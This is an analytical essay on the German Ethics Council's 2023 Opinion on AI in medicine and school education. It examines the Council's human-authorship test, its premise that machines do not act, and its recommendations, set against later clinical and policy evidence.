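# The German Ethics Council's 2023 recommendations on AI in medicine and school education

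## The German Ethics Council's 2023 Opinion and its test for AI

The German Ethics Council's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023) is a 402-page Opinion on artificial intelligence (AI). The Council asks what happens to people when they hand machines tasks that only people used to do. It examines four fields: medicine, school education, public communication (mainly how social media platforms select and moderate content) and public administration (mainly software that scores risks for welfare offices and the police). It makes nine recommendations for medicine and eleven for schools. *Humans and Machines* (2024) is an official English translation of the Opinion's summary and recommendations.

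The Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) is a standing body of independent experts that parliament created through the Act on the Establishment of the German Ethics Council (2007). The President of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, appoints members to its 26 seats, half on the Bundestag's proposal and half on the federal government's. Members serve for four years and may serve a second term (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2024). They may not sit in a federal or state parliament or government. The Council writes Opinions on request or on its own initiative and sends them to parliament and the federal government, neither of which has to follow the advice.

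### Origin and authors

According to the Council, Wolfgang Schäuble, then President of the Bundestag, requested the Opinion in October 2020. He asked for a multidisciplinary study of the ethics of human–machine relations to complement the work of two parliamentary commissions, one on AI and one on vocational training. Judith Simon, who led the Council's working group, gives an earlier date in her slides for a later talk, *KI Im Klassenzimmer* (Simon, 2023). She writes that the enquiry came in March 2020 and the working group started in August. An informal enquiry probably preceded the formal letter in October, since the group had already started by then, but neither Simon nor the Council explains the difference.

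The Council finished its substantive work in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, and published the Opinion on 20 March 2023. The Opinion mentions ChatGPT, but the Council did not have time to rebuild its analysis around it. Most of the examples are systems that recognise patterns in images, calculate risk scores or choose exercises for pupils. In the Council's newsletter, *Künstliche Intelligenz zur Erweiterung menschlicher Entfaltungsmöglichkeiten einsetzen* (2023), the chair admitted to underestimating how forcefully chatbots like ChatGPT would enter daily life.

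The Council's chair was Alena Buyx, a medical ethicist. Simon, the working group's spokesperson, is professor of ethics in information technology at the University of Hamburg and had become deputy chair of the Council by the time Sommer (2025) interviewed her for *Denken bleibt Pflicht*. The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, a former minister of state for culture, and the neuroscientist Susanne Schreiber were both deputy chairs in 2023. Nida-Rümelin was also Simon's deputy in the working group and presented the philosophical chapters at the launch. The Council's press release lists its 24 members at the time (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023), of whom five held doctorates in law and four in theology. The Council got some of its technical knowledge from outsiders. Four scientists, including Ulrike von Luxburg and Matthias Bethge, spoke at a public hearing in February 2021, and other specialists advised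 on schools and medical diagnosis.

### The test

The Council's standard is human authorship, a person's capacity to originate their own actions, guided by reasons, and so to be responsible for them. Authorship does not require freedom from outside influence. The Council writes that people who obey an authority or keep to a tradition still count as authors of their actions, as long as they can take a position towards it, whether they resist or give in. The Council asks whether each use of AI expands or diminishes human authorship and the conditions for responsible action.

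Applying the test starts with describing what work passes from the person to the machine, and how much. In narrow replacement, AI takes over one step of a professional's work. In moderate replacement it takes over several linked steps, and in far-reaching replacement most or all of the work. The Council sets out this scale for medicine and applies the same idea to schools. It regards complete replacement in medicine as still largely fictional, but already real in a few areas. The more of the work a system replaces, the more closely the Council wants people to examine it.

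Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily and check it too little. Because of it, a system that a hospital or school installed only as an adviser can gradually come to determine decisions, even where the rules leave every decision to a person. Narrow replacement may therefore go much further in practice than the official division of labour suggests.

After the degree of replacement come its effects on people. Replacement is always somebody's decision, and whoever takes it is exercising authorship. The Council's main concern is therefore with everyone else, above all with those about whom the system produces its results. Their options may expand, for instance because a professional now decides on better information. They may also diminish, often without anyone having intended it, and the Council describes three ways in which this happens:

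- People come to depend on a system and are helpless when it fails. Deskilling, the loss of knowledge or practical skill because people delegate a task and no longer practise it, deepens this dependence.
- People adapt to the software, accepting its default settings and its suggestions until its categories become their own.
- Older options disappear, as when people need a smartphone to take part in some ordinary activity.

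Suppose a clinic uses image-recognition software for the first search for tumours in its scans, replacing only a narrow part of the doctors' work. Patients benefit because earlier detection leaves them more treatments to choose from. Doctors have less monotonous work and perhaps more time to talk to patients, but they read fewer scans unaided and may slowly lose the ability to do so. If they begin to accept the software's results without checking them, patients lose too, because nobody has really judged their case. The German Ethics Council lists all of these benefits and risks, and recommends keeping the software while requiring doctors to check its results for plausibility and train to maintain their skills.

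The last step is to weigh these effects for each group. The Council gives no formula for this, but it asks for particular attention to vulnerable and disadvantaged people. It also sets some general conditions: those affected should know how decisions about them are made, someone must clearly be responsible, it must be possible to track whether the system serves its purpose, and someone must watch for slow side effects. People can apply the test in good faith and still disagree, as the Council's own members did over software that infers pupils' attention and emotions from classroom recordings. Some members wanted a ban, while others would not rule out future use under strict conditions.

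The Council's chair stated the result more sharply at the launch. Buyx (2023), in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*, said that AI must expand human flourishing and options for action and must not diminish them. Taken literally, this rule would forbid many applications that the Council recommends, because the Council finds that expanding them for some people often diminishes them for others. Simon made this point at the same press conference, and it is a better guide than Buyx's rule to how the recommendations work.

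### The premise: machines do not act

The test treats only people as possible authors, because the Council defines acting, in the strict sense, as doing something purposively, intentionally and under one's own control. Machines change the world, sometimes very flexibly, but in the Council's view they do not intend the changes and therefore do not act. Since only someone who acts can answer for an action, machines bear no responsibility.

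The Council analyses responsibility as a relation with five parts: who is responsible, for what, towards whom, before which authority and under which norm. In a hospital, for example, a doctor might be responsible to patients for the use of diagnostic software, before a court or the doctor's own conscience, under the duty not to harm. Only a person can be responsible, though several people may share responsibility, such as the developer, the hospital manager and the doctor. The Council adds that if machines could act, they could be responsible too, and we would have to treat them as persons. It considers treating them as persons inappropriate now and for the foreseeable future.

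It is hard to tell how firmly the Council holds this premise. In one passage it denies that machines are genuine actors, "at least" at the present state of development. In another it calls it questionable whether a machine could ever have the kind of reason-guided life that people have. In a third it concludes from the nature of the human body that nobody can simulate thinking at all. Buyx was blunter. She asked whether machines could ever match human intelligence or act with full intention, and answered no. The Council does not distinguish between claims about the systems of 2023 and claims about every possible machine, which need much more support.

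The main philosophical objection comes from functionalism, which defines a mental state by what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour it leads to. Pain, on this account, is whatever state is typically caused by injury and makes a creature cry out and protect the injured part. If functionalism is right, having a mental state does not depend on being made of a particular material. A computer could then in principle have intentions, as a brain can, and the Council's premise would be false of some possible machines.

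The Council gives three replies. The first comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that a functional description leaves out what an experience is like for the one who has it. We could know everything about how a bat navigates by echo and still not know what it is like to be a bat. This is a serious problem for functionalism as a theory of consciousness, but the premise is about intention, and the Council largely assumes that only a being with experiences can intend anything.

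The Council's second reply is the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In the Council's version, a person in a closed room receives numbered questions in Chinese through a slot, looks up the ready-made answer for each number in a table, and passes it out. To people outside, the person seems to know Chinese, but neither the person nor the room as a whole understands it, only whoever wrote the table. The Council concludes that software likewise matches inputs to outputs without understanding what they mean.

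Functionalists have long answered that the understanding might belong to the whole system of person, rules and room, a reply Searle discussed in 1980. The Council denies this in half a sentence, without argument. Its version of the thought experiment also makes the machine simpler than it needs to be. A language model such as ChatGPT has no table of finished answers, and no Chinese speaker decided which reply should go with which question. This difference doesn't affect Searle's original argument, which concerns the manipulation of symbols by rules in general, but the Council's conclusion about who "really" knows Chinese applies poorly to such a model.

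The Council favours the third reply, embodied reason. Following the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, it distinguishes the physical body from the lived body that feels, moves and meets other people. Human beings learn to think with a lived body and in the company of others, from birth. Much of what they know is practical know-how that nobody can write down as rules, and even remembering involves interpretation that depends on a person's present situation. The Council infers from this that there is a limit to how far anyone can formalise or simulate human reason. This is a persuasive description of human thinking, but a functionalist can accept all of it and still ask why intentions could not arise in some other way, a question the Council does not answer.

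The Opinion reports rival accounts from the study of technology and concedes that they can conflict with its own. Actor-network theory, associated with the sociologist Bruno Latour, counts technical systems as actors alongside people. The sociologist Werner Rammert distinguishes three levels of agency: causing a change, being able to operate differently, and intending what one does. Machines reach the first two. The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that a system can be a moral agent without intentions if it interacts with its surroundings, operates autonomously and adapts. Such a system would be "accountable" for its conduct but not "responsible".

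Of these, Floridi's account is the hardest for the Council to dismiss, because he agrees that machines lack intentions but still says that they act. The Council responds partly by choosing a narrow concept of action, to keep the class of actors from growing without limit and to preserve useful distinctions. Floridi and Rammert agree with the Council that responsibility requires intention. The Council adds that when a system causes harm, the institutions that chose to operate it can be held responsible.

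### What depends on the premise

Most of the Council's practical advice does not depend on its view that machines lack intentions. The Council wants developers to test products with medical and educational experts, wants schools and clinics to protect personal data, and wants professionals to learn what the systems can and cannot do. Its reasons are that machines make errors and people fall into habits when using them. A functionalist could give the same reasons, since a machine with intentions could still misread a scan, and a doctor who relied on it would still get out of practice.

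The premise matters more where the Council rejects the complete replacement of doctors and teachers. It argues that patients and pupils need a personal counterpart who bears responsibility. But a machine's inability to bear responsibility cannot settle the matter alone. When software grants or refuses a loan automatically, the Council holds the people who developed and deployed it responsible. By the same reasoning, the operator of a clinic without doctors could be held responsible for the harm it caused. To rule out such a clinic, the Council also has to show that patients in complex treatment are worse off without a human being who knows their situation and talks to them. Studies of patients can provide evidence on this question about care, whatever machines turn out to be.

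## AI in diagnosis and treatment

The German Ethics Council orders its medical examples by how much of a doctor's work the software takes over. It starts with software that reads breast X-rays, moves on to prostate cancer, where AI can help at nearly every stage, and ends with chatbots that some people use instead of a therapist. The differences in degree are gradual. For example, an algorithm might only warn an anaesthetist when a patient's risk of dying during an operation rises, but a later version might also change the dose of the anaesthetic.

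### Reading mammograms

About 71,400 people in Germany, nearly all of them women, develop breast cancer each year, and they have a better chance of survival if doctors find it early. In the national screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Early computer-aided detection programs did not come into wide use because they raised too many false alarms. The Council reports that deep learning, in which a neural network learns from very many example images, has improved the results considerably.

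The Council cites a study by McKinney and colleagues (2020) as evidence, writing that AI reduced false positives (scans wrongly judged suspicious) by 5.7 percent in the United States and 1.2 percent in Britain. McKinney and colleagues give these figures as absolute reductions, in percentage points, so the effect was larger than the Council's wording suggests. If radiologists wrongly flag 10 in every 100 healthy women, a fall of 5.7 percentage points leaves about 4, while a fall of 5.7 percent leaves more than 9. The Council also gives the impression that doctors achieved these results with the help of AI, but McKinney and colleagues compared the software's own readings of stored scans with doctors' earlier decisions. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well doctors and the software work together.

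The software in that study came from Google. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a later test of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The software found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but it correctly cleared slightly fewer healthy women (94.3% versus 95.2%). The later test therefore did not reproduce the fall in false positives that the Council cites for Britain.

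Better evidence on doctors working with AI comes from the German screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software tagged scans as "normal" if it rated them highly unsuspicious. Radiologists first read the scans it rated highly suspicious without help, and the software raised an alert and marked the suspicious area only if the radiologist had found nothing. Radiologists saw this alert for 2,233 women and changed their assessment for 1,077, of whom 204 turned out to have cancer.

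Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same number of women (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software, so this was not a randomised trial. Some used it mainly for scans it had already tagged as normal, and the researchers had to correct for this statistically. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, which might never have harmed some of these women. The Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women, also found more cancers with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the trial's detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports no increase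 in cancers that surfaced between screening rounds.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had looked at the scans tagged as normal, which made up 56.7% of the total. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. Among 154,891 such scans in the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers that the software alone would have missed, but they recalled 1,905 women in the process. The Council holds that doctors may not delegate the duty to check a machine's results, which rules out leaving these scans to the software. It does not say how to weigh the large benefit to those 20 women against the nearly 1,900 recalls that found no cancer.

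### Prostate cancer, from scan to surgery

The Council uses prostate cancer, which about 68,600 men in Germany get each year, to show how AI can come to be used in one step of care after another. Doctors usually first suspect the cancer after a blood test. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) then shows suspicious areas, and software can outline them and lay the MRI over a live ultrasound image, so that the doctor knows where to take tissue samples. Other software analyses microscope images of the tissue, or simulates treatments on a "digital twin", a computer model of the patient. For the operation, more than 140 German hospitals use the da Vinci system, whose robotic arms make the cuts.

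A surgeon steers the da Vinci system throughout an operation, so it is a poor example of AI replacing a surgeon. The Council also mentions AI-controlled robots that independently identify the edges of a tumour and manoeuvre inside the body, but it names none and cites no studies of them.

The Council also writes that overlaying the images raised the detection of cancers needing treatment from about 50% to over 90%. This increase came from MRI. The Council cites *Diagnostic accuracy of multi-parametric MRI and TRUS biopsy in prostate cancer (PROMIS)* (Ahmed, El-Shater Bosaily and colleagues, 2017), a trial in which 576 men had an MRI scan, a standard biopsy and, as the reference, a much denser biopsy with samples every 5 millimetres. MRI detected 93% of the significant cancers and the standard biopsy 48%. Radiologists read the scans, and the doctors who took the biopsies did not see them,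 so the trial tested neither AI nor the overlaying of images. MRI also raised many false alarms. It correctly cleared only 41% of the men without significant cancer, whereas the standard biopsy cleared 96%.

The Council's other source, *Classification of Cancer at Prostate MRI* (Schelb et al., 2019), did test AI. It compared a neural network with radiologists' assessments in 62 men and found that the two performed about equally well. When the radiologists and the network both found a scan suspicious, 67% of the findings were correct, compared with 48% for the radiologists alone. This small study supports using AI as a second opinion, which is more or less what the Council recommends, but it provides no evidence that AI nearly doubled detection.

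The Council's argument for keeping doctors in charge, which does not depend on these figures, is that a treatment plan must take account of a patient's whole situation, including other illnesses, interests and values, and that even advanced AI cannot do this. A man choosing between surgery and radiation, for instance, has to decide which side effects he could live with. The Council also expects some patients to refuse AI even where it is medically superior, and asks for clear rules that protect both their choice and the doctor's freedom to decide on treatment.

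### Chatbots as therapists

The Council considers psychotherapy one of the few areas where machines already largely or completely replace health professionals. Many apps offer a kind of cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. When a therapist assigns such an app for exercises between sessions, it differs little from a paper worksheet. But anyone can download most of these apps, and a person who uses one without seeing a therapist is in effect having therapy with no human involved.

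The Council sees advantages in these apps. They are always available and can reach people who live far from a therapist or who would otherwise get help too late. Some people tell a machine more than they would a person because they feel less shame. Where there are too few therapists, supporters argue that a chatbot is "better than nothing", a phrase the Council takes from a 2019 article that its chair, Buyx, co-wrote.

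The objections are mostly practical. Nobody checks the quality of many of these apps, and it is often unclear what happens to the data. Most chatbots advise suicidal users to call a crisis line, but they cannot alert the emergency services themselves. Users may become dependent on the app, or believe that a human therapist is answering. People who already get poor care may feel that the health system is giving them an inferior substitute. The Council also reports a worry that health systems will use the apps as a reason to employ fewer therapists.

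In 2023 the Council could find few studies of such chatbots. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues have since tested Therabot, a chatbot that writes its own replies, in a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders (*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 2025). *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that symptoms improved more in Therabot users than in people on a waiting list. According to *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (Dartmouth, 2025), users also said they could trust it about as much as a mental health professional and communicate with it about as well.

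The Therabot trial is good evidence that a carefully built chatbot is better than nothing, at least for people like those in the trial. It also weakens the Council's doubt that people can trust a chatbot as they trust a therapist. But the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it cannot show that Therabot works as well as a human therapist, and its result does not apply to the untested apps that worried the Council. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, takes a position close to the Council's. In Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), he said that nothing replaces in-person care, but there are far too few providers for everyone who needs it.

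### Systems that nobody can explain

Even the developers of some AI systems cannot reconstruct how the system reached a particular result. The Council does not think this always matters. Doctors already use devices they only partly understand and treatments whose mechanism nobody fully knows. The Council accepts such systems as long as suitable bodies can trace and check their internal processes well enough, and in many cases it is satisfied if the doctor checks whether the result is plausible for the patient.

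The Council sets a stricter rule for systems whose proposals gravely affect a patient's survival or basic quality of life. People must be able to explain and interpret how such a system basically works, so that those who use it can decide for themselves. If a system cannot meet the transparency requirements for its application, even with the help of research on explainable AI, the Council rules out its use in that area of care. It wants a broad public debate to decide which areas these are. This rule is among the strictest in the chapter but is not included in the nine recommendations.

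How much the rule would forbid depends on what counts as an explanation. The mammography software in the German study uses several deep neural networks to give each examination a score between 0 and 1. It marks an area for the radiologist to examine when it raises an alert, but not when it tags an examination as "normal". If the rule required a full account of how the networks arrived at each score, it would probably exclude the kind of software that the Council presents as useful. The Council more likely has in mind a general account of how a system works and results that a doctor can judge.

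One could object that patients care more about whether a system works than whether anyone can explain it, and trials can show that it works, as they do for drugs whose mechanism is unknown. The Council could reply that trials measure average results, while an explanation can help a doctor notice that the system has gone wrong for a particular patient. This is a good reason to choose the explainable system when two are equally accurate, but a much weaker reason to ban an opaque system that would save more lives.

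### Testing and data

In recommendation 1, the Council asks developers to work closely with the licensing authorities and medical societies when developing, testing and certifying products, so that weaknesses are found early. This is partly because software changes often. During the German mammography study, the manufacturer updated its product ten times and the AI models in it three times, so a certificate for the first version would have given doctors only limited information about the last. Conditions also differ between clinics. When researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, the data differed enough from earlier data that they had to reset the thresholds for flagging a scan as suspicious.

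Recommendation 2 concerns the data that developers use to train and test a system. The Council wants monitoring and documentation duties, beyond those already in law, to ensure that the data reflect the patients' age, sex, ethnic background and other illnesses. Otherwise a system may work well on average but badly for a particular group. Eisemann and colleagues found that detection rose in every group they examined, by 12 to 23 percent, but they grouped women only by age, breast density and whether it was their first screening.

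In Recommendation 4, the Council calls for strict privacy standards and for people to be properly informed when anyone collects, processes or passes on their health data. It refers to its 2017 work on data sovereignty, its term for people's responsible control over how data about them are used. These demands are hard to reconcile with AI's need for data, since the mammography software alone was trained on more than two million images. The Council also complains that some people interpret data protection law too restrictively and that some rules are out of date. For example, until June 2022 a Bavarian law did not allow patient data to leave the hospital.

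### Access and training

In recommendation 5, the Council says that an AI application must be available to all relevant groups of patients if careful studies have shown it to be superior to conventional treatment. In recommendation 6, the Council asks medical schools and training programmes to quickly start teaching doctors to use such applications, and other health professions to add similar courses.

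The Council does not say which outcome has to be superior. AI-supported mammography finds more cancers, and Eisemann and colleagues think this is enough to justify urgently including it in screening guidelines. But some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, and Sánchez notes that the Swedish trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses. A health ministry that wanted to follow recommendation 5 would have to decide whether to wait years for data on these outcomes. Waiting could also harm women if it delays their treatment.

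### The patient's relationship with the doctor

In recommendation 8 the Council says patients must know in advance everything about their treatment that matters for their decisions. The more of the work AI takes over, the more explanation and support they need. It also says clinics should counter patients' feeling that doctors see them only as data, and must not use AI to cut staff or to devalue talking to patients. The German mammography study met only part of this recommendation. Screening sites informed women about the software, but the ethics committee did not require individual consent, and when a woman had her scan, nobody yet knew whether a radiologist would use AI to read it.

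The Council sets its firmest limit in Recommendation 9. It says that completely replacing a doctor with an AI system endangers patients' welfare, and that a staff shortage does not justify doing so. It adds that patients, especially in complex treatment, need a person who takes responsibility for planning, carrying out and monitoring their care.

The US state of Utah is moving towards this limit. Early in 2026 it let an AI from Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Patients pick a drug they have taken before and answer clinical questions, according to Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026). *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 patients and lists a shortage of providers among the problems the pilot addresses. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that the permission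 covered only renewals, so a human had made the original decision to prescribe.

According to Quarles, the AI can renew a prescription without a clinician involved at the time. Recommendation 9 probably does not forbid this, because the AI takes over only one step and a human chose the drug. Renewing a familiar drug is also fairly simple, so the Council's reasons are much weaker here than they would be for cancer treatment. Patients may still lose something, since a doctor renewing a prescription for depression, for example, might notice that the patient has got worse. An AI that chose the drug without a doctor would come much closer to the complete replacement that the Council rejects.

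Responsibility for mistakes is harder to settle. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the health law professor Michelle Mello said courts had not yet decided whether Doctronic would bear the responsibility a doctor normally has. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. If courts hold such companies liable, patients will at least be able to seek compensation from them.

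### When AI does better without the doctor

Recommendations 5 and 9 are compatible as long as doctors and AI perform better together than either does alone. If AI performed better without doctors, the recommendations would conflict, because giving every patient the superior treatment would mean leaving the doctor out.

Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which this seemed to happen. Doctors worked through written descriptions of patients, and researchers scored their diagnostic reasoning. Doctors who could use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. AI has improved a great deal since GPT-4, so the gap between AI and unaided doctors could well be larger today.

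This trial measured scores on paper cases, not patients' health, and somebody had already examined the patients and written down the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's work. It therefore does not show that patients would do better without doctors. AI also does not outperform doctors in every task. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer, although the margins of error overlap. The Council can therefore recommend both wide access and a human reader in mammography without contradiction.

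Where AI alone makes better diagnoses, the Council would probably say that a correct diagnosis is only part of treatment. Someone still has to take responsibility for the patient, explain the choices and find out what the patient wants. Recommendation 5 compares AI with conventional methods and does not mention removing doctors. A hospital could therefore let AI make the diagnosis and have a doctor plan the treatment with the patient.

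This division of labour is sensible but fits poorly with the Council's demand that doctors check the machine's results. If doctors override correct diagnoses more often than they catch wrong ones, their checks will harm patients on balance. The Council would then have to let doctors accept some diagnoses without judging them independently, or defend a check that makes care worse. In its text, the Council does not say which it would choose. The choice should probably depend on whether trials show that a doctor's check helps with the particular task, with the doctor still responsible for talking to the patient and deciding on treatment.

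## AI in school education

The German Ethics Council bases its advice for schools on Bildung, a German concept of education as the formation of a free and responsible person. Bildung includes knowledge and skills, but pupils must also learn to judge what they know and use it responsibly. The Council thinks they need other people for this. A good teacher can make pupils curious and be a role model for them. Pupils properly understand a subject only when they connect it with their own lives.

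In schools, the Council applies its test of human authorship by asking whether a tool fits the view of the learner as a person capable of self-determination and responsibility. A tool does not pass this test just by improving marks. The Council is wary, for example, of programs that rely heavily on points and rewards to keep pupils practising, because they may condition children more than they educate them and it is unclear who decides which behaviour counts as right.

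The test is hard to apply to a single program. The Council does not object to vocabulary trainers, although they do nothing for a pupil's moral judgement, because they take over only a small part of the teaching. The test therefore makes most sense when applied to a pupil's whole schooling and to how much room a tool leaves for what it cannot teach.

### Tutoring systems

The Council's example of narrow replacement is Subkraki, a program for practising written subtraction in primary school. It sets exercises and identifies the misunderstanding behind a wrong answer. It then explains the steps using a similar problem, so pupils can find and correct their own mistake.

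Subkraki is an intelligent tutoring system, software that estimates what a learner knows and chooses tasks, hints and feedback to match. Developers have built such systems since the 1970s, usually with four parts. A knowledge model contains the rules of the subject and can solve the tasks, and a student model records what the pupil seems to know. A teaching component compares the two and picks the next hint or task, which an interface shows to the pupil.

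The student model depends on learning analytics, the collection and analysis of data on individual learners. The following illustration is not from the Opinion. Suppose a program puts the chance that a pupil has mastered a type of subtraction at 0.40. Pupils who have mastered it still slip and answer wrongly 10% of the time, and pupils who have not mastered it guess correctly 20% of the time. Of 100 pupils like this one, 40 have the skill, and 36 of them will answer the next question correctly. Of the other 60, 12 will guess correctly. After a correct answer, the chance that the pupil has the skill is therefore

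36 / (36 + 12) = 0.75.

A wrong answer lowers the estimate from 0.40 to about 0.08, because only 4 of the 52 wrong answers come from pupils who have the skill. Two correct answers in a row would instead raise it from 0.40 to about 0.93, and the program might then move on to something harder.

To estimate whether a pupil has mastered a skill, the program needs a list of skills, tasks that test each one, and a record of every answer. Its developers also need answers from many other pupils to estimate how often people slip and guess. If these rates are wrong, the program will misjudge pupils. For instance, if a tired pupil slips 30% of the time, a wrong answer should lower the estimate only to 0.20.

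Even an accurate estimate covers little of what the Council means by Bildung. A teacher can learn from it that a pupil can subtract, but not whether the pupil enjoys mathematics or knows when subtracting is useful. The Council also worries that software built around small tasks and quick successes could make pupils less willing to tackle problems that take a long time, though it says AI might help train pupils to tackle such problems once researchers understand the effects better.

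Snappet, a Dutch program that some German primary schools use, takes over more of the teacher's work. It gives each child exercises that match the curriculum and the child's progress. The teacher uses the results to plan lessons and help individual children. The Council cites a study of 79 primary schools in which pupils who had used Snappet for five months did better in a standardised test and were more motivated.

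AutoTutor, from the University of Memphis, could largely replace a teacher. It talks with learners about subjects such as physics and philosophy, and uses cues including their facial expressions and posture to detect whether the material is too hard or too easy. The Council warns that children may come to believe that a machine with a face or a natural voice has a mind. It also observes that developers increasingly design tutoring systems to work alongside a teacher.

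### Robots and recordings in the classroom

A telepresence robot takes the classroom place of a pupil who has to stay at home for a long time, for example because of a chronic illness. The Council describes AV1, a small robot with a camera, microphone and loudspeaker that the pupil controls from a phone or tablet. The pupil can use it to look around the room, raise a hand, show confusion and whisper with classmates. The robot helps the pupil keep up with lessons and remain part of the class.

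AV1 fits the Council's test better than any other tool in the chapter because it gives a child more contact with people. But it is of little use as an example of AI, because a person steers it throughout, as with the da Vinci surgical system, and a robot that only transmits sound and pictures hardly needs AI.

Classroom analytics systems analyse the behaviour of a whole class and its teacher, sometimes from audio or video. TeachActive, for example, shows teachers whether their methods get pupils to participate actively. Such data might also reveal that a teacher unintentionally treats girls and boys differently. As an extreme example, the Council describes schools in China that use cameras, microphones and devices worn by pupils to record their heart rate, social behaviour and emotional state.

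The Council objects partly because people behave differently when they think someone may be recording them. Pupils may become less free and less motivated even if nobody looks at the data. Schools could also use the data for other purposes, such as punishing pupils for poor results or teachers for poor evaluations. The Council therefore wants to know in each case how detailed the data are, who can see them and for what purpose.

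### The split over attention and emotions

In recommendation 11, the Council's members express scepticism about audio and video monitoring in classrooms. They agree that analysing pupils' attention and emotions in this way is not justifiable with the technology available in 2023. Many systems were built on the assumption that everyone has the same six basic emotions and that software can read them from faces. Researchers dispute this, and a system that is less accurate for some children could lead teachers to treat those children unfairly. The Council also demands stronger evidence of benefit in schools than elsewhere, because children are vulnerable and the school has power over them.

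The Council's members disagree about whether schools should be allowed to monitor pupils closely in the future. Some would not rule it out if studies proved that it improved learning and if its effects on privacy and autonomy were acceptable. Others consider the effects on privacy, autonomy and justice unacceptable in general and want a ban. Better technology could persuade the first group but probably not the second, who mainly object to watching children so closely at all.

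The Council's text is inconsistent about whether monitoring can be acceptable. In its general discussion, the Council writes that such invasive data collection is incompatible with Bildung and must be rejected. That would rule out monitoring even if it were proven to improve learning, but the members disagreed about this. Recommendation 11 reflects their views better because it gives both positions.

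The European Union has since settled much of the dispute by law. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited using AI to infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission interprets this as a ban on inferring emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, and says it covers emotion recognition systems that infer students' interest and attention.

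The ban would probably make it illegal for a German school to use AutoTutor's facial analysis, which the Council described without objection. A tutor that detects frustration only from what a pupil types probably remains legal. Software that tracks where pupils are looking without inferring an emotion may also remain legal, so the Council's disagreement about monitoring attention still matters.

### What schools should use AI for

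Recommendations 1 to 3 cover the purpose of AI in schools and how much of it to use. In recommendation 1, the Council says schools should choose tools that fit their idea of education, including the formation of personality, and use them as one element in the relationship between teachers and pupils. In recommendation 2, it calls for weighing the benefits and risks of every use, with strong protection for autonomy and privacy. It sees special opportunities in removing barriers, for example by providing graphic material for blind children or helping autistic children practise social skills.

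In recommendation 3, the Council says tools are in principle less problematic if they replace only individual elements of teaching and demonstrably expand what their users can do. Here too, it wants stricter evaluation the more of teaching a tool replaces.

How much of a teacher's work a tool replaces is a poor guide to whether it helps people learn. A subtraction program that replaces little of that work can still set the wrong exercises if it misjudges how often pupils make careless mistakes or guess. The word "demonstrably" in recommendation 3 is more useful, because schools need evidence that a tool works for pupils like theirs, in the way they intend to use it.

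In recommendation 8, the Council asks for more research and above all more testing in everyday school life. The Snappet study took place in schools, but the results the Council reports from it concern test scores and motivation. The Council also wants to know how AI affects problem-solving and the development of children's personalities, and studies of those effects would probably need to run much longer than five months.

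### Certification and the German states

In recommendation 4, the Council calls for standard certification systems to help school authorities, schools and teachers choose products. The criteria should be transparent and cover successful learning in the full sense of Bildung. The Council also supports a proposal for permanent centres for digital education that serve several states. In recommendation 5, it asks developers to work with authorities, educational societies and the people affected to find faults early, including bias and designs that make software seem human.

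Certifying that a program protects pupils' data is much easier than certifying that it helps develop their judgement. The benefit may depend partly on how pupils and teachers use the program. A useful certificate would have to specify the age group, amount of use and teacher support with which the program has worked.

Most of this is up to Germany's 16 states, which run the schools, not the federal parliament, which requested the Opinion. So far the states have been quicker to provide tools than to certify them. By December 2023, Saxony-Anhalt had given all its teachers access to its own versions of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, as the education researcher Felicitas Macgilchrist reported at the Council's webinar on ChatGPT in the classroom. The states have since jointly developed telli, a chatbot for schools.

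Vodafone Stiftung's *KI in der Bildung* (2026) names telli and the commercial platform fobizz as ways schools use generative AI, and lists another platform, AIS, as forthcoming. The foundation still sees a need for quality-assured tools and wants their development to be based on evidence. The states' joint project eduCheck digital is working on common checks for digital teaching materials. This is a step towards recommendation 4, although such checks do not by themselves show that pupils learn from the materials.

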